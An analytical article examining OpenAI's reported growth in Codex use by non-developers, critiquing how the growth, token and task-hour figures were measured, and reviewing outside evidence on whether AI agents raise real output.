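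At outside organizations, people with sales, marketing and recruiting job titles devote a large part of their Codex use to documents, presentations and similar material. Executives and managers also use Codex more for such material than junior staff do, but engineering operations account for the largest share of use at most levels of seniority.

OpenAI's June report shows that many knowledge workers, whom OpenAI classifies separately from developers, use Codex to write code as well as for other work. In a given week, 72% of knowledge workers had Codex produce material such as documents, images or spreadsheets, 47% used it for engineering operations, 46% had it write code and 41% used it for research.

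One user OpenAI chose as an example is Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University, who has Codex write scripts that update assignments, calendars and announcements on a course website. By Inoue's own estimate, this saves four to five hours a week. The work is administrative, but Codex does it by programming, which fits OpenAI's argument in February that a good coding agent is also useful for other work on a computer.

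The same is true inside OpenAI, where more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). A finance employee who once waited for an engineer to write a script can now ask Codex for one, though someone still has to check the results for errors such as dropped rows.

### Growth from a very small base

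Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users, 189-fold among organizational users and 12-fold within OpenAI.

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* puts the starting share of organizational users who used Codex, in August 2025, at just above 0%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting count, so 189-fold growth could mean going from 100 people to 18,900 or from 10,000 to 1.89 million. OpenAI's staff had the smallest growth multiple because many of them already used Codex.

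Johnston and colleagues' method probably also exaggerates the increase in their growth chart. They labelled each person by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026 and applied that label to earlier months. Someone who tried Codex in August and gave up by the spring would presumably have no label and be missing from the starting count. This applies to developers too, so it affects the size of the multiples more than the comparison between the groups. The estimates also come from a 3% sample, which may contain very few non-developers from August.

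OpenAI said that knowledge workers were growing more than three times as fast as developers, but Codex could still have been adding more developers because it had more of them to begin with. For example, if 1 million of 5 million users were knowledge workers and 3.75 million were developers, growth of 30% among knowledge workers and 10% among developers would add 300,000 knowledge workers and 375,000 developers.

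Some of the growth rates OpenAI reported can't have lasted long. In its June report, OpenAI put the growth of data analysis by knowledge workers at 110% a week, which would multiply it about 1,700 times in ten weeks. Most of this category was data labelling (sorting or tagging records), so the figure is little evidence of whether people were using Codex for harder kinds of analysis.

### Did the April release cause the growth?

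Johnston and colleagues mark three product changes on their growth chart: the Mac app, which arrived together with access for Free and Go users; the Windows app; and a "Knowledge Work App Update", which is most likely the April release. They do not estimate the effect of any of the three.

New models make it even harder to tell why people joined. Kahn linked the growth in February and March to both the desktop app and GPT-5.3-Codex, a stronger model released at about the same time. When OpenAI announced 3 million users, it credited GPT-5.4 with record activity on agent tasks. Someone who joined in late April may have come for the plugins, for a better model, or because a colleague had recommended Codex.

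Codex's overall user counts show no lasting increase in growth after the release. Weekly users grew by roughly 280,000 a week between early March and early April, then by about 500,000 a week over the next two weeks, which ended five days after the release. From then until the end of May, they grew by fewer than 200,000 a week. These rates are rough because OpenAI announces round numbers. Office workers could also have become a larger share of users even as overall growth slowed.

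The timing fits much better inside OpenAI. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from close to zero in January to about 20% in early April, then to about 75% within a month. But OpenAI was also running training sessions and collecting feedback on Codex at the time, and its staff may well have had the new features before the public. There is therefore little reason to expect the same jump at a law firm that only installed the April version.

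Skills are the closest the paper comes to measuring plugins. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. This doesn't mean that 26.6% used a plugin, because the figure covers five kinds of skill:

- skills that come with Codex, such as image generation
- separate skills from OpenAI, such as one for handling PDFs
- skills in plugins from OpenAI's catalogue
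- other skills that belong to a recognized plugin
- skills that users or companies write for themselves

OpenAI added image generation in the April update, so the figure could include a user who only asked for a picture. But it probably misses some people who used plugins. For example, it would not count reading a mailbox through the Outlook Email plugin, because that plugin has no skills.

Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth especially to plugins and custom skills. This is good evidence that people took up the new format, but outside OpenAI they used skills mostly for technical work. Skills had spread further within OpenAI, where 50.9% of conversations about coordination, such as messages and meetings, used at least one. The paper has no separate figures for thread automations, SSH connections or the GitHub review pane.

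People who install plugins are probably more enthusiastic already and might have used Codex just as heavily without them, so even an exact count of plugin users would not show the plugins' effect. OpenAI could measure that effect by switching plugins on at randomly chosen companies first and comparing them with companies still waiting. The later rollout of computer use in the EU and the UK offers a weaker comparison, but OpenAI announced no similar delay for plugins.

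July is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and the merged desktop app on the same day. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI then reset everyone's usage limits and kept a five-hour cap switched off. The more generous limits alone could have brought back people who had run out of usage.

### Why tokens and task hours don't measure value

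By June 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was generating 56 times as many output tokens across ChatGPT and Codex as in November 2025. For legal staff, the increase was 13-fold. These increases don't necessarily mean that staff completed more work, such as reviewing more contracts. Codex also uses more tokens when it retries a failed step or writes an unnecessarily long memo. Moving a task from a chatbot to an agent raises the count too, even if the result is the same.

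To better gauge the amount of work, Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, made the estimates for a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had let OpenAI train on their data. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May. For requests estimated to take eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

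People seem to be giving Codex bigger jobs. But some of the rise could come from people using it more often, since one large request in a month is enough to count.

The estimates also say nothing about whether Codex succeeded. Axios describes them as time saved, but the time saved depends on what happens afterwards:

time saved = time the task takes without Codex − time spent explaining, checking and fixing

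Suppose a report would take an analyst eight hours. Johnston and colleagues would count asking Codex for it as an eight-hour request, whether or not the result is useful. If the analyst spends one hour explaining the report to Codex and three hours checking the result, Codex saves four hours if the report is usable, but the analyst loses four hours if it is useless.

They tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is reasonable for telling short programming problems from long ones, but they report no such test for memos or sales briefs. OpenAI calls the thresholds directional.

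Small differences in method can also change a result a lot. OpenAI wrote in its June report that roughly half of users ran more than one Codex task at once at some point during the day. Johnston and colleagues found that only about a third of outside users did so at any point in a week. They counted only tasks in separate threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds, which may explain some of the gap.

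Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objects that every metric in the paper comes from OpenAI. The company has an obvious interest in showing that agents are spreading, but the paper also reports some unflattering numbers, including that fewer than 1% of individual users had tried Codex in the past month. The counts seem believable. The inference that other companies would benefit from using agents as heavily as OpenAI does is weaker.

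### Evidence on results

Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. The agent collected new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. A graduate student Hall hired to audit the work found that the agent had missed some data and miscoded other data, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone with PhD-level training. This was a single task done with Claude Code rather than Codex, but it shows that a finished-looking document can contain errors that take an expert to find.

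In a larger comparison of activity with output in software, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reported that downloads did not rise to match. Johnston and colleagues cite the study and attribute the gap to the human work that remains after the code is written. Reviewing is one example of that work, and He and colleagues studied reviewers who were overloaded by it.

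The study doesn't cover office work, and it spans several generations of AI coding tools, so it can't isolate Codex's effect. But it gives strong reason not to assume that output grows in proportion to activity, even in software, where tests catch some mistakes. In an office, the equivalent of a software release might be a signed contract or a decision based on a report, and Codex's usage data include neither.

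There is less evidence on office work. In a field experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but showed little sign of taking on more or different tasks. That tool was an assistant, and an agent like Codex could have a larger effect.

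McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The figure covers every kind of AI, so it provides almost no direct evidence about Codex. A company could save time with Codex and use it to improve service, which might not affect profit for years. The profit effect could also have grown at companies that already reported one, without changing the 37%.

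OpenAI attributes slow results to companies having to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology. Its June report compares Codex to electric motors, which brought large gains only after factories changed their layouts to suit them, a process that took decades. This may be right, but it would also excuse almost any disappointing result in the meantime. A better test would be to follow similar teams with and without Codex and measure things they already care about, such as how many days the month-end accounts take and how many corrections they need.
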